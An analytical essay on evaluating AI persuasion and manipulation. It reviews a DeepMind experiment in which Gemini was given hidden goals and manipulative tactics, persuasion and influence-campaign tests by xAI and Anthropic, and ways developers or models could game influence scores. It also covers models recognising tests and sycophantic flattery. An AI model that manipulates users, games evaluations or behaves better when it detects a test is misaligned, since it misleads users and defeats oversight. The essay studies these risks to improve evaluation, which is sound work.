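Google DeepMind has published one of the largest experiments on manipulation by an AI. In nine studies in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people learn about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. It also had instructions either to use manipulative tactics or to avoid deception.

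The researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and false promises. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's messages when it had explicit instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Both versions of Gemini changed people's policy views more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other. The explicit instructions did increase some of the belief changes about investments and supplements.

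Counting tactics would therefore make one version look more than three times as bad as the other, while measuring belief change would make them look about the same on policy. The tactic count still matters because the version with fewer tactics may have persuaded people mainly with ordinary arguments, which would make the same change in belief less objectionable.

The study also found that people were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Gemini may have made these appeals when someone was already resisting, so the finding doesn't show that they backfire. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to test that.

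Some participants also had to act on their new views by deciding whether to donate part of a bonus to a campaign, invest it, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. They made these choices immediately after the conversation, and the session ended with a debriefing that included a video and a compulsory quiz. The study has no delayed measurement. A later survey would have shown only what remained after the debriefing, and many of the beliefs concerned invented funds and supplements that people would never encounter again. A follow-up on the policies would still have been useful.

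Other evaluations published in 2026 are even further from measuring lasting change. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a game in which Grok tries to get another language model to say a codeword within 15 turns, without saying it first. Grok 4.20 succeeded in 8% of games, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4, and xAI concludes that the new model doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. That conclusion seems too strong, since the game involved no people and xAI itself calls the test "particularly simple".

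Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could run influence campaigns, such as one to discourage people from voting. According to a summary in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the test took place on a simulated social media platform. The test may show how well a model can organise such a campaign, but a simulation can't show whether the campaign would persuade real voters or how long the effect would last.

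*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the companies, tested whether models would agree to argue for things like radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. Models can therefore differ greatly in what they will argue for, even if six of them had similar effects in ordinary policy discussions. Willingness is much easier to measure than belief change, and a refusal prevents harm whatever the effect would have been. But because the study tests deliberate misuse, it provides little evidence about how a model influences someone who only wants advice.

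Of these four evaluations, only Google DeepMind's measured people's beliefs, and it measured them only on the day.

### Can people agree on a standard?

One objection to scoring influence is that the standards are controversial. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing for a deliberative poll, and some people will disagree with their choices. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their idea of good influence comes from Western liberal democracy and may not suit, for example, a Confucian tradition. Their data are all American. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a system that passes in one country could fail in another.

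Deliberation can also be wrong. An AI might use relevant evidence that the briefing left out and move people in the opposite direction from deliberation for good reasons. Penalising it for this would be a mistake, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one. They consider differences that benefit the company behind the model especially worrying.

This makes the benchmark better suited to flagging AI systems for investigation than to grading them. A flag can be useful even if people disagree about the exact threshold, provided that somebody checks what triggered it. Disagreement also matters less when several standards lead to the same judgment. If an AI makes people less accurate, relies on fear, moves them away from the results of deliberation and leaves them angry when they learn how it worked, few people would defend it. Cases in which the standards conflict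 are harder to judge, and a single combined score would hide those conflicts.

### What happens if developers train on the score

A score may stop being a good measure once developers train systems to improve it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore say that developers should not use their benchmark as a training target. The 65 proposals and the poll results are public, so a model could learn which way opinion moved on each proposal and push users in that direction by any means available. Its score would rise while its influence on every other subject stayed the same or got worse.

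Other scores could also be gamed. An influence budget limits how far a system may change people's views, and a chatbot could stay within it by refusing to discuss anything controversial, including the facts. If the score rewarded people's later approval of how their views had changed, the chatbot could learn to make them feel good about having changed.

Retention would be particularly easy to manipulate. Suppose a chatbot moves people's views by 6 points and 3 of those points remain after three months, so retention is 50%. If the developer adds flattery that raises the immediate effect to 12 points, but the extra 6 points wear off completely, retention falls to 25%. The chatbot looks half as worrying, although its lasting effect is still 3 points. Regulators who want to limit lasting influence should therefore look at the follow-up effect itself.

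Developers could make the test harder to game by letting an outside group choose the questions and keep them secret until afterwards. New deliberative polls would provide such questions but are expensive. The group could also read a sample of the conversations to check how the AI had changed people's minds. Secret questions won't help if a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave better. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 showed signs of recognising a test about 9% of the time, and the company warns that it may also do so without any sign of it in its output. Occasional surveys of ordinary users, with their consent, would be harder for a model to detect.

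Influence is still worth measuring despite these concerns. Training on what users like can already reward flattery, and a measure of influence that isn't used in training can at least reveal when this happens.

### Results that arrive too late

A six-month follow-up can't inform a decision that a company has to make next week. For example, Grok 4 was one of the six models in the comparison with deliberative polls, and by April 2026 xAI had tested two successors to it.

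Google DeepMind (2025) defines its threshold for harmful manipulation in terms of substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before first releasing it to the public. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A long follow-up doesn't fit this schedule unless the company delays the release.

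The company could instead use a quick test to decide whether to release a model and a slow one to learn how much of the effect measured by the quick test lasts. If follow-ups of several models showed that 15% to 40% of their effect on policy attitudes remained after three months, the company could expect a new model with an immediate effect of 10 points to have an effect of 1.5 to 4 points after the same period. A follow-up of the new model would later test that estimate. This works only if new models persuade people in much the same way as old ones. If a model gained its influence through friendship over many weeks, a much larger share of its effect might last, so the company would need new follow-ups whenever people change how they use its product.

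Late results are also still useful because replacing a model doesn't undo its effects on users. If a follow-up found that an old version had left thousands of users with a false belief about a medicine, the provider could still contact them to correct it, and could check whether the new model makes the same claim.

Both the model and the standard it is judged against can go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of their other questions to need new polls soon.

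### Averages that hide opposite shifts

A benchmark that compares only averages could give a sycophantic chatbot the same score as one with no influence, because the shifts of supporters and opponents may cancel out.

Measuring the spread of opinion, as *DeliberationBench* does, partly solves this problem. If ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points beforehand, the rise of 0.11 would be equivalent to everyone moving about 4% further from the average. That change is tiny for each person and would not show up in the average rating. But the spread can stay the same even when people change their minds, for example if some supporters become opponents and an equal number of opponents become supporters. Researchers should therefore also report how people moved relative to their starting views.

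Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect, if the difference is as large as the overall effect. Researchers should also decide in advance which subgroups matter.

Rare but serious harm is harder still to detect. In ordinary use of Claude, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. At that rate, an experiment with 4,088 participants would contain about three such conversations, far too few to noticeably change any average. Researchers would have a better chance of finding such harm in records of millions of conversations, linked to later surveys of consenting users.
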